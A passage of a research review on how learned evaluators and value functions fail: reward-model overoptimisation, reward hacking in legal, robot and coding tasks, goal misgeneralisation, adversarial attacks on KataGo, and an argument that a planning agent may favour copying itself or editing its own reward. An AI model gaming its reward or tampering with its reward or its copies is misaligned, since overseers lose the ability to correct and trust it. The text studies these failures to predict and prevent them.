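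σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the fraction of possible answers that suit a given question. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the data give no reason to think that any other answer is better than average. The most one can hope for is therefore the best of the suitable answers among those 2M, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows only like the square root of a logarithm.

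Under this rule, more data helps only a little. Ignoring p and the constants, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable improvement by about 40%. The divergence permitted during optimisation should grow with the logarithm of M, so each additional unit of divergence needs about 2.7 times as many comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested how peak quality depends on M, using a 70-billion-weight gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion weights, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A linear fit in √(log M) explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak quality. For the smallest reward model, a linear fit in log M did about equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. They selected or reweighted existing answers without training a chatbot, and they too used a model in place of human judges. The bound explains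 why improvement levels off, but whether quality declines after the peak depends on the errors of the particular reward model.

Overoptimisation can also occur when a chatbot is trained directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality. Correcting the training objective for length did not prevent the decline in measured quality and might have made it worse.

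*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that limited optimisation of an imperfect reward can improve on the present state of affairs, but that a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the reward contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. The theorem applies to a stylised model and does not establish where current systems fall between these two outcomes.

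### Why a low average error is not enough

The reward model in the praise example is very accurate on ordinary answers. When it compares a correcting answer with an agreeing answer, both drawn from the base policy, it scores the correction higher 99% of the time. It makes serious errors on 0.2% of answers, so a test on 1,000 random answers would include about two of them. Strong optimisation still produces a chatbot that agrees with the user in 88% of its answers.

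Best-of-N selection can multiply an answer's probability by at most N. If badly overrated answers make up a fraction ε of the base policy's output, they make up at most Nε after selection. An error rate of 0.2% is reassuring when N is 4, because the bound is 0.8%, but when N is 1,000 the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Whether an error rate is low enough depends on how hard someone will optimise, which average error on old data doesn't measure.

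Where a reward's errors lie matters as much as how many there are. Zhang and colleagues, whose rubrics often failed to separate strong answers, worked out how errors at different levels of answer quality affect the trained policy. Errors among the best answers matter most, and their effect grows exponentially. A reward that is wrong only about those answers can look acceptable after a little optimisation, but the trained model's win rate in comparisons then collapses. Errors about poor answers do much less damage because training makes those answers rarer.

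A formula in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows how little pairwise accuracy can reveal. Suppose that the scores of right and wrong answers are normally distributed, with right answers scoring higher on average and wrong ones varying more. Best-of-N then helps at first and later hurts. The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring right answer at roughly

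N = exp((μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2 × (σ_wrong − σ_right)²)),

where μ is a mean and σ a standard deviation. Take two invented reward models that both give right answers a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers a mean of 0.

| Standard deviation for wrong answers | Accuracy on pairs | N at which wrong answers catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 74% | About 270,000 |
| 1.3 | 73% | About 260 |

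The formula is a rough approximation, but in it a difference of one percentage point in accuracy corresponds to a thousandfold difference in how much selection the reward model can withstand. A benchmark of ordinary size might not detect a one-point difference in accuracy.

Benchmark accuracy can also mislead because benchmarks use answers from other models, while training applies a reward model only to the current chatbot's answers, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared reward models by how much the language models trained on them improved, as scored by another reward model treated as the truth. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was negatively correlated with this improvement, and accuracy on examples from the training questions predicted it better. Some errors even help, because they prevent training from stalling at mediocre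 answers.

The most extreme errors can occur on inputs very different from any in a benchmark. Tests show that even top-ranked reward models can score gibberish above good answers.

Theory and benchmark comparisons partly support the prediction that equally accurate evaluators can differ widely once someone optimises against them. However, none of these experiments compared reward models with the same accuracy that differed only in their errors among the highest-scoring answers.

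### A reward for sounding like a lawyer

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward that ignored whether the answer was right. They wrote the reward by hand as a weighted sum of the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length. Because this reward is a linear rule with known cues, the failure is easier to trace than in a learned reward model.

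During training, the average reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, but the true reward (+1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer) stayed close to zero. The model was also tested on 320 new questions.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Gave an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Right, when it gave an answer | 55.6% | 65.7% |
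| Average length | 107 words | 193 words |
| Average number of citations | 0.06 | 0.61 |

The average true reward stayed nearly flat, going from 0.10 before training to 0.03 after. Before training, right and wrong answers nearly cancelled out, whereas afterwards the model had almost stopped answering. A developer who watched only the average could have missed this change.

Length seems to be the main cause. The instructions asked for the answer at the end, the model could write at most 256 tokens (word fragments), and the reward kept increasing for text longer than that. Responses grew to fill the limit, so the final line may have been cut off. The model might also have learned to avoid committing to an answer, and Sahoo and Shenk note that they cannot distinguish between the two explanations without testing the model at a higher limit. The 65.7% comes from only about 35 answers, so it is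 weak evidence that the model could still reason about law. They trained one model once, so the size of the effect could differ in another run.

Unlike the 2022 gold scores, accuracy did not rise before it fell. On a smaller set of 84 questions, it dropped from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of the 476 training steps, while the reward rose. The covariance formula allows for this, because optimizing a score that has no useful relation to quality under the base policy brings no early gains. Before training, responses that looked more lawyerly were, if anything, slightly less likely to be right. The legal reward is a poor example of a heuristic that stopped working, because its cues had not been shown to predict correct answers to these questions to begin with.

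Sahoo and Shenk had also built a separate score to detect responses that merely looked expert. The score depended mostly on length, so training raised it to its maximum along with the reward, and they could no longer use it to tell responses apart.

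## How do value functions fail when rewards, dynamics or behaviour change?

A value function can become wrong even without strong optimisation pressure if the rewards, the environment or the agent's behaviour changes after the agent has learned its estimates.

### Learning from later estimates

Q-learning, a common version of temporal-difference learning, applies this update after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

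Q(s, a) is the estimated value of taking action a in situation s, r is the reward that follows, and s′ is the next situation. The "max" term is the highest estimate among the actions available in s′. The discount is γ, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the old estimate and a new one made a step later.

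The result is a single number for each situation and action, with no record of where it came from. The quantity it estimates is the average of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

over everything that might follow. That average depends on the rewards, on the dynamics (which situations follow from which actions) and on how the agent will act later. If any of these changes, the true value can change at once, while the stored number changes only with new experience.

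Suppose that an agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to a room where the next step pays 10, and the right path leads to a room where it pays 4. With a discount of 0.9, the stored values are 9 for left and 3.6 for right. Any of these changes would make left no better than right:

- The left room stops paying, so going left is worth 0.
- Someone reroutes the left path into the right-hand room, so both paths are worth 3.6.
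- The left room also has an exit that costs 20, and the agent starts stumbling through it on three visits out of ten. The room is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, and going left is worth 0.9.

### Stored values and planned values

In the first case, an agent that relies on stored values must unlearn the old reward one step at a time. With a learning rate of 0.5, its estimates change as follows.

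| Trips left since the change | Stored value of the left room | Stored value of going left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 |
| 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 6.75 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 2.81 |

The agent makes four worthless trips before the value of going left falls below 3.6. The first trip doesn't affect the choice at the fork, because the room's estimated value is still 10 when the agent walks in. Even with a learning rate of 1, the agent would waste two trips.

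A planner stores the map and the rewards instead, and works out the values when it needs them. Once told that the left room gives no reward, it compares 0.9 × 0 with 0.9 × 4 and goes right immediately. If nobody tells it, it also has to visit the room to find out, but one visit is enough. Researchers call the planner model-based and an agent that stores values model-free.

An agent may never correct a value that is too low. Suppose the left room's reward stays at 10 but the right room's rises from 4 to 20. Going right is now worth 18, but its stored value is still 3.6, so an agent that always follows the higher value keeps going left and never discovers the change. The agent would test an overestimate by acting on it, but it has to explore sometimes to test an underestimate like this one.

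Psychologists have used a similar test on rats since the early 1980s. They train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unattractive away from the lever, for example by pairing it with illness. When the rat returns to the lever, pressing no longer delivers food, so the rat cannot learn the food's new value by pressing. After moderate training, rats typically press much less, as a planner would. After long training, they often keep pressing, which is consistent with relying on a stored value that experience has not yet corrected. Attempts to reproduce this effect of long training in people have had mixed results.

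Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, ran a related test on simulated agents. The agents searched a 10-by-10 grid in which four locations gave average rewards of 0, 25, 50 and 75. Some agents only stored values, while others also learned where each move led and rehearsed remembered moves after each real step to update their values faster. Some of each kind could watch an expert for the first ten episodes. The expert then left, and in one experiment the researchers also swapped two randomly chosen rewards without telling the agents.

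Performance fell at first for every type of agent except the one that stored values and learned alone. That agent had often settled for poorer rewards, so its performance probably had less room to fall. All the model-based agents recovered. Performance fell most in agents that had stored values while imitating the expert's movements, but it also collapsed in these agents when the expert left and the rewards stayed the same. Their values were unreliable away from the expert's routes, so a change in behaviour was enough to make their performance collapse.

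The simulations support the prediction that stored values mislead an agent for longer than planned ones after a reward change, but they test it only partly. Swapping two of the four rewards leaves the best location unchanged half the time, so the averages mix harmful changes with fairly harmless ones. All the agents also kept learning, whereas a value function that developers freeze after training would stay at the level shown in the top row of the table.

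### Five sources of change

The fork shows what can happen to one stored value. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, classify changes by splitting each step of an agent's interaction into five parts:

p(s) × p(o | s) × p(a | s, o) × p(s′ | s, a) × p(r | s, a, s′).

Distribution shift can change the situation in which an episode starts, what the agent observes, which action it carries out, what happens next or what reward follows. The action changes, for example, when engineers run the same trained agent at lower numerical precision.

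Wibowo and colleagues tested how three learning algorithms respond to a change in each part. DQN picks the action with the highest learned value. A2C and PPO learn a policy (a rule for choosing actions) directly and use a value function to judge whether actions turned out better than expected. The agents had to reach a target in a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles, seeing only the cells around them. The researchers changed one part after 250 episodes and continued training for another 150. The table gives the average success rate over five runs.

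| | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 95.8% | 81.3% | 73.3% |
| Start on a different side | 55.3% | 72.4% | 59.3% |
| View shifted by one cell | 44.0% | 55.6% | 75.6% |
| Action scores rounded | 86.7% | 82.0% | 80.7% |
| Obstacles move | 80.4% | 58.5% | 45.8% |
| Rewards rescaled | 74.7% | 62.6% | 67.9% |

PPO was still improving when the changes came, so its higher figures do not mean that a change helped. Each algorithm had a lower average under every change than without one. Moving obstacles harmed PPO most, but DQN recovered better from them than from the other larger disruptions. Several of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

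The success rates are moving averages over 50 episodes, so a single failure can lower them by at most two percentage points, and the study's measure of immediate impact could hardly show a large effect. In the reward change, the reward for reaching the target fell from 10 to 1 and the penalty per move rose from 0.0001 to 0.1, so ten moves now cancel out the reward. Success rate counts only whether the agent reaches the target, so a lower rate does not necessarily mean the agent is acting badly under the new rewards.

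Wibowo and colleagues found similar reversals in published results for robot-hand tasks. PIE-G lost about 30% of its performance when colours changed a lot and 81% when the camera moved a lot, while SGQN lost about 64% and 43%, respectively. As with take-the-best and tallying, which method held up better depended on what changed.

A theorem in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Qian, Storkey and He, 2026) suggests why changed dynamics can be especially damaging. It bounds how much worse an agent's choices can be in use than in training. In an episode of H steps, the part of the bound due to different starting situations grows with H, but the part due to different dynamics grows with H². This is because changed dynamics can push the agent further off course at every step, not just at the start. The theorem assumes that the rewards stay the same, and actual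 losses may grow more slowly than the bound.

### Actions missing from the data

When an agent's own learning leads it to new situations while the environment stays the same, Wibowo and colleagues call this a problem of data coverage rather than a shift. The value function must still estimate values for situations unlike those it was trained on, so the risk of error is the same.

The problem is most serious in offline learning, where an agent learns from a fixed record of someone else's behaviour. Imagine an endless task in which every reward is 0, so every action is truly worth 0. In each situation, the record contains one action and lacks another. The network has to guess the value of the missing action by generalising, and suppose that its guess is always 1 point above its estimate for the recorded one. If the recorded action has value Q, the update moves it towards 0 + 0.9 × (Q + 1),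 because the "max" picks the missing action. The estimates settle where

Q = 0.9 × (Q + 1), which gives Q = 9.

The unrecorded action then has an estimated value of 10, even though every reward is zero. A generalisation error of 1 point has grown to 10 points, and an agent that acts on these estimates will take the unrecorded action in every state.

This can happen even if the guesses are not too high on average. If ten missing actions have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the ten estimates is too high by about 1.5 on average. Taking the maximum therefore turns random error into systematic error, as best-of-N selection does with a reward model's scores. An agent learning online would try the overrated action, get nothing and lower its estimate. An offline agent can't try the action, and a longer record of the same behaviour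 still wouldn't include it.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

The agents described so far have the right goal but outdated or missing information. An agent can also learn to pursue a feature that happened to accompany the reward in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated this failure experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguished it from incompetence because the agent keeps its skills in the new environment and uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

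Their best-known example is CoinRun, a platform game. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts that the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When researchers placed coins at random, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but ignored the coin and ran to the end. In a later experiment by other researchers, an agent learned to follow a red expert through a set of spheres. It then followed a red "anti-expert" through them in the wrong order, despite receiving negative rewards.

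In CoinRun's training levels, "go to the coin" and "go to the right" worked equally well, so the rewards did not favour either one. The agent's later behaviour shows which rule it had learned, but not whether the fault lay in its value function, its policy or both.

Researchers must also rule out confusion before concluding that an agent has the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) includes such a check in a game where a mouse collects keys to open chests. The test levels had at most three reachable chests, so any keys beyond three were useless. The number of keys the mice carried suggested that they could still competently pursue keys as a goal.

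Brown and Young (2026) provide the most systematic evidence on which goal an agent learns, in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, then trained some of them further with a different object. Afterwards, they put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which one it reached first.

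The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent, although they had never been trained to choose between two goals. Brown and Young fitted a score for every object to each agent's choices, using the same formula that turns a reward model's scores into probabilities. The scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs not used for fitting. This consistency makes a wrong goal harder to notice, because the agent's behaviour does not look erratic.

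Among 108 agents trained without distracting objects, shape usually influenced later choices more than colour. After the second stage, the agents still placed some value on features from the first, even when the second goal lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued it more and the second goal's new feature much less than they otherwise would.

A model of animal learning from the 1970s, which partly inspired the researchers' own theory, shows how this can happen. The model predicts reward by adding up the weights of the features present, then adjusts their weights in proportion to the prediction error. Suppose a goal gives a reward of 1. If an agent starts with both weights at 0 and learns about "black" and "cross" together, each weight ends at 0.5. But if earlier training has already given "cross" a weight of 1, a black cross produces no prediction error, so "black"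 stays at 0.

Both features are equally valid cues in the final stage, but their weights depend on the earlier stages. So cue validities in the latest training data are not enough to predict how such an agent will choose when the features are no longer correlated. Brown and Young's experiments test this directly, but only for small networks in mazes.

### Encircled groups in Go

KataGo, a program for the board game Go, plays far better than any human when it can search ahead. Its network suggests promising moves and estimates the chance of winning from each position. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents trained to beat KataGo. During training, they could use KataGo's network to predict its replies. They lost even to amateur players, but one won all 1,000 of its games against a version of KataGo playing without search, according to *Adversarial policies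 in Go*, the project's website. That version plays at the level of a top-100 European professional.

The winning method is to form a small group of stones, let KataGo surround it and then surround KataGo's ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring at many points but doesn't. It still estimates a high chance of winning for many moves after its position has become hopeless.

Ring-shaped groups are rare in KataGo's self-play training games. One hypothesis is that the network judges a group's safety by passing local counts from stone to stone. That shortcut would work for almost every shape but could miscount in a ring. Its average error in ordinary games would be tiny, and ordinary opponents would have little reason to expose it.

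Searching further ahead helps, but it may not correct the network's overestimate. Search works out the consequences of moves exactly until it stops, then relies on the network to evaluate the position. If the capture comes after that point, every line KataGo considers may contain the same overestimate, and comparing more lines does not remove it. The 2022 attack could win even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move.

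KataGo's developers later added positions with such rings to its training. *Beyond the Board* reports that a newly trained attacker still beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, and in 27% when it searched 16 times as many. The attackers also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no apparent reason. In another defence, researchers repeatedly trained new attackers and trained KataGo against them. The final version resisted the original attack but lost about 90% of its games to a variant. Correcting the known errors therefore improved KataGo's evaluation but did not make it reliable against an opponent that looks for new ones.

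### A planner that searches for high values

KataGo's errors made it lose games when someone else searched for them. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that a capable agent's own planning can lead it to such errors. He was responding to David Silver and Richard Sutton, who expect future AI systems to learn mainly by reinforcement from their own experience.

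According to Byrnes, an agent chooses between plans by their estimated value, and these estimates are least reliable for inventive plans. The reward corrects the value function after the agent carries out such a plan, but for some plans the correction comes too late. Byrnes's examples are an agent copying itself to other computers or editing its own reward function.

An invented example shows how strong the effect of search can be. A planner compares 1,000 familiar plans and 10 novel ones. True values in both groups have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but the estimates have random errors with standard deviation 0.1 for familiar plans and 2 for novel ones. Although novel plans make up only 1% of the options, one of them gets the highest estimate about half the time. That plan's true value is about 0.9 on average, compared with more than 3 when a familiar plan has the highest estimate.

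Other alignment researchers reply that a sensible agent would not search this way. In their view, the agent uses its planner to get what it wants, and it does not want a high reading from its own value function. People plan by pursuing lines of thought that already look useful, rather than by listing every possible course of action and choosing whichever feels best. Someone who wants to reach a shop has no reason to look for a route that would merely fool their judgement. An agent that cares about the outcome could also distrust plans unlike anything it has tried.

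This reply is convincing against the idea that an agent will deliberately try to deceive its own value function, but less so against the invented example, in which the planner only compares options. There, the agent needs to know that its estimates for novel plans are unreliable. If it knew this, it would discount a novel plan's estimate to a fifth, the share of the variance that comes from true value, and would then nearly always choose a familiar plan. But KataGo's misplaced confidence shows that a value function can be wrong with no sign that its estimate is unreliable.

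Continued learning is another possible safeguard, but an agent's own actions can limit what it learns. *More examples of goal misgeneralization* points out that even for an agent that never stops learning, each action is a test and everything before it is training. A single action could stop the learning process. Byrnes adds that an agent may avoid the experience that would change its values. Many people refuse addictive drugs, even though they would find them rewarding, because they do not want to become addicted. Similarly, the agent in the fork example never learned that the right-hand reward had risen, because its own estimate kept it away.

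The Go results support only part of Byrnes's argument. They show that a very strong planner can have a value function with serious errors in rare situations. However, KataGo's search seldom reached those situations in self-play, and researchers exposed the errors by training an opponent to find them. No one has tested how often an agent's own planning would reach such situations in a more open environment, where it can invent new kinds of plan. Researchers could measure this by giving agents with the same value function increasing amounts of planning and comparing the estimated value of their chosen plans with the reward those plans earn.

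## Can such failures be predicted before training or deployment?

A bad evaluation is easy to explain afterwards. One can say that a reward model prefers long answers because length once went with quality, or that it prefers short ones because its developers overcorrected. The psychologist Stephen Newstead raised a similar objection to ecological rationality in a 2000 commentary on Todd and Gigerenzer. His example was the errors people make on syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Psychologists had proposed at least five heuristics to explain these errors, such as accepting the most believable conclusion or choosing the most cautious one. All five predicted people's answers reasonably well, and one could defend most of them as sensible habits in daily life. Newstead wrote that it "would clearly be circular" to pick the heuristic that fits best and then declare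 it ecologically rational.

Todd and Gigerenzer's reply to their critics describes a solution, which is to state conditions that researchers can measure beforehand. Their example is the recognition heuristic: if you have heard of only one of two cities, guess that it is the larger. Suppose this guess is right 80% of the time, and a person who has heard of both cities picks the larger one 60% of the time. Someone who has heard of half of 100 cities, and guesses at random when they have heard of neither, is then right on about 68% of all pairs. Someone who has heard of all 100 is right on only 60%. If people with these measured percentages do no worse when they have heard of more cities, they are not using the heuristic.

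Explanations of why learned evaluations fail need to be tested the same way, by taking measurements before training and using them to make a prediction that the training results could contradict.

### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

The most thorough test so far is *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which trained simulated robot arms against reward models that score a video of each attempt. The instruction was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. An unsuccessful attempt counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the upper drawer ended more than 20 mm further open than it started. The simulator records each drawer's position, so the researchers could count these outcomes without relying on the reward model.

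The main reward model, Robometer, estimates the probability of success from the instruction and eight frames of the video. It stayed fixed while the robot's policy learned from 5,040 attempts per training run. For comparison, the researchers trained the same initial policy on the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. The initial policy succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Training changed these rates as follows, in percentage points:

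| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True opening of the middle drawer | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All five training runs with Robometer raised both rates. A developer who watched only the success rate would have seen steady improvement.

In a second study, which began from a different policy, Luo and colleagues compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training. Of the attempts that had first failed without opening the wrong drawer, 302 succeeded after training and 189 failed by opening the wrong drawer. Training had mostly replaced attempts that achieved little with attempts that opened one of the drawers.

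### How easy failures hide the error

A developer could also have tested Robometer before training. A common measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850. But when the only failures were wrong-drawer failures, it was 0.539, barely better than guessing.

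Luo and colleagues show how the two figures fit together. If λ is the share of failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer, then

overall AUROC = λ × (AUROC against wrong-drawer failures) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC against other failures).

The initial policy failed 424 times, 72 of them with the wrong drawer, so λ is 0.17 and

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850.

In most of the other failures, the robot made little progress, which is easy to see, and these cases dominate the average. Robometer's overall AUROC would still have been 0.76 if it had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success. The overall AUROC also depends on the mix of cases, and the same reward model would get 0.73 if wrong-drawer failures made up half of all failures.

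The researchers had Robometer rescore recorded videos with different instructions to find out which cue it was using. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, and those that had opened the top drawer averaged 0.60. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, no group averaged more than 0.02. Robometer's scores therefore depend on the kind of task but hardly at all on which drawer the instruction names. An open drawer is a good cue for success when most failures open no drawer, but it cannot distinguish the right drawer from the wrong one.

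### When a failure becomes more common

Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, as the covariance result for chatbots describes. Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common when its average score is higher than the average for the outcomes it can replace. On the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure can replace any other attempt. Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32. Successes and wrong-drawer failures should therefore both become more common, even though successes score slightly higher.

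We can roughly estimate the size of the effect by assuming that every attempt scored its group's average, which is about 0.18 for the other failures. At β = 2, reweighting by exp(β × score) would then raise successes from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, and lower other failures from 69% to 47%.

The result of strong optimisation depends more on which attempts score highest. Luo and colleagues saw this in a restricted version of the experiment, where training could only choose among 24 fixed noise inputs to the policy. In one run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4. Across the five restricted drawer runs with Robometer, the growth in wrong-drawer failures had a correlation of 0.80 with the gap between those failures' average score and the overall average, and 0.10 with the AUROC between successes and wrong-drawer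 failures. Five runs are too few to rely much on the exact figures.

### Predictions made before training

On a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block and ignore a decoy cube, which was either blue or nearly the same red. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position. In one scene with the near-red decoy, 74% of its stacks used the cube in the first position, and 78% still did after the researchers swapped the cubes. A wrong stack therefore mainly replaces a correct one, so the relevant comparison is between the two. With the near-red decoy, Robometer scored stacks from the second position higher, whichever cube the robot had used.

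The researchers fixed a prediction for each of three placements before training.

| Placement | Average score, wrong stacks | Average score, correct stacks | Prediction for wrong stacks | Wrong stacks before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy | 0.67 | 0.55 | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Target second, near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.73 | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Target first, near-red or blue decoy | About 0.45 | 0.67 | No increase | 18% → 0% |

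All three predictions were right. Training on the true outcome eliminated wrong stacks in every placement, so the increase in the first row came from the reward model.

The result also shows that the prediction depends on which behaviours are treated as competing. The average score across all attempts, including those that stacked nothing, was between 0.30 and 0.34. Comparing wrong stacks with that average, as on the drawer task, would have predicted an increase in all three placements, which would have been wrong for two of them. Luo and colleagues based their choice of comparison on the initial policy's behaviour, so it did not require knowing the outcome. For a chatbot, it may be harder to work out which answers replace which.

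They also tested the explanation by changing the reward. After each attempt, they returned every object the instruction did not name to its starting position in the simulator, rendered the frames again and had Robometer score the new video. Moving the wrong object then added nothing to the score. The average score of wrong-drawer failures dropped from 0.61 to 0.19, below the overall average of 0.27, so the rule now predicted no increase. After training on this reward, wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9 points, about as much as with the true reward. Wrong stacks disappeared in the stacking placement where they had reached 69%.

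Rendering the videos again without moving any objects back did not help, which confirms that the improvement came from the reset. A cruder repair gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm. The initial policy had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes, and training on this rule cut successes to 25. The reset requires a simulator and a list of the objects that should not move.

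Finally, the researchers ran the drawer policies on a physical robot without further training, with 120 trials for each row below.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True opening of the middle drawer | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with other objects reset | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The difference in wrong-drawer failures between Robometer and the true reward is 14 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. The trials show that the learned fault carries over to a real cabinet. They do not test training on real video, although Robometer also scored the initial policy's wrong-drawer failures far above average on real video (0.59 against 0.10).

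In nine studies, the rule correctly identified the five where a learned reward produced more wrong-object failures than the true reward, and the four where it did not. Seven of the nine predictions were made before training. This answers Newstead's objection for one kind of failure, so the prediction that a failure grows when it scores higher than its competitors counts as tested. But the nine studies are not independent, because they share two tasks, two reward models and three initial policies.

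### Forecasts for language models

A similar method works for chatbots, at least for a while. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, altered a reward model to give more or less credit for headings, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. Before training, they sampled several answers to each question from the current chatbot and scored them with the old and new reward models. The forecast for each feature was its covariance with the change in score. They then did 54 training runs on a model with 1.7 billion weights.

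In 20 cases the forecast had the same sign for all six starting chatbots, and after 200 steps its direction was correct in all 20. It explained 82% of the variation in how much headings, list markers and length changed. The researchers excluded two of the eight edits from these results, under a rule set in advance, because answers kept growing until many hit the length limit, so the forecast is untested on the most extreme behaviour. When they replaced the reward model with one of three others trained on different data or a different base model, a forecast with no refitting explained 66% of the variation.

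Wang and colleagues also tried forecasting from the effect of each cue alone, by deleting headings or list markers and recording how much the score dropped. That explained only 50%, and only 7% of the change in length, compared with 84% for the covariance. Editing one cue at a time shows what a reward model responds to, but training reinforces whatever correlates with a high score in the chatbot's own answers, including features that nobody thought to edit.

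The forecast did not hold up as long for quality. The researchers ranked six edits by how much each would widen the gap between the reward and a measure of quality from two stronger reward models. The predicted ranking was almost perfect between steps 20 and 30, with a rank correlation of 0.94, but the correlation had fallen to −0.77 by steps 160 to 200. A short trial run would also have misled a developer, because the observed ranking reversed later in training. The ranking of the three replacement reward models did not reverse. Wang and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation at a later checkpoint because the answers have changed by then.

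Whether a failure will grow and how soon it will take over are separate questions. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied the timing in language models that learn to exploit loopholes in programming tasks. It defined the onset as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts exploited the loophole. Models that exploited it more often at the start did not always reach the onset sooner. The order of the tasks, the learning rate and the number of attempts per task also mattered. The researchers fitted a simulator to ten training runs of a small model and used it to predict the onset for a larger model under eight other training plans. The typical error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of each plan. The method requires a detector for the loophole, so it can forecast the timing only of a known failure.

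### What benchmark scores predict

Developers often choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well scores on its own benchmark predict results in later use. Scores correlated strongly with the results of best-of-N selection but were a less reliable guide to the results of reinforcement learning, which could drop considerably if the reward model and the chatbot came from different model families. The highest-scoring reward model was therefore not always the best choice for reinforcement learning.

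Other comparisons found that a reward model's benchmark accuracy can fail to predict how well a chatbot trained with it will perform. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same chatbot with two reward models that had similar benchmark accuracy. The reward rose steadily both times, but one chatbot kept improving and the other collapsed on general, scientific, coding and instruction-following tests. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) likewise found that a higher benchmark score did not necessarily lead to a better chatbot, and that a reward model's vulnerability to exploitation mattered more. A reward model with 7 billion weights tended to make answers longer, while one with 72 billion kept their length much more stable.

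*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports rank correlations between benchmark results and later performance. The best of three benchmarks had correlations of 0.26 for best-of-N selection and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, while the other two stayed below 0.15. These benchmarks concern individual users' preferences, which may be harder to predict than general quality.

These correlations may be weak partly because, as the drawer task suggests, a benchmark averages over many failures. Most of them may be easy to recognise, so a good score can hide errors on the failures that training makes more common.

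### A procedure for checking an evaluator

The evidence supports a check in four steps, which a developer can carry out before training or deployment.

1. List the cues that might influence the evaluator. Known biases such as length and confidence are a start. A search for rewordings that reverse a choice, like the one in *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, can turn up others.
2. Collect cases from the intended setting, produced by the system that the evaluator will judge, and have reliable judges label them. For each cue, calculate its validity and how often the evaluator follows it. A cue that the evaluator usually follows but that has a validity below one half should cause systematic errors.
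3. Sort the failures into kinds, such as vague answers, confident mistakes and unnecessary refusals. Compare the average score of each kind with that of the outcomes it could replace, and calculate accuracy separately for each kind.
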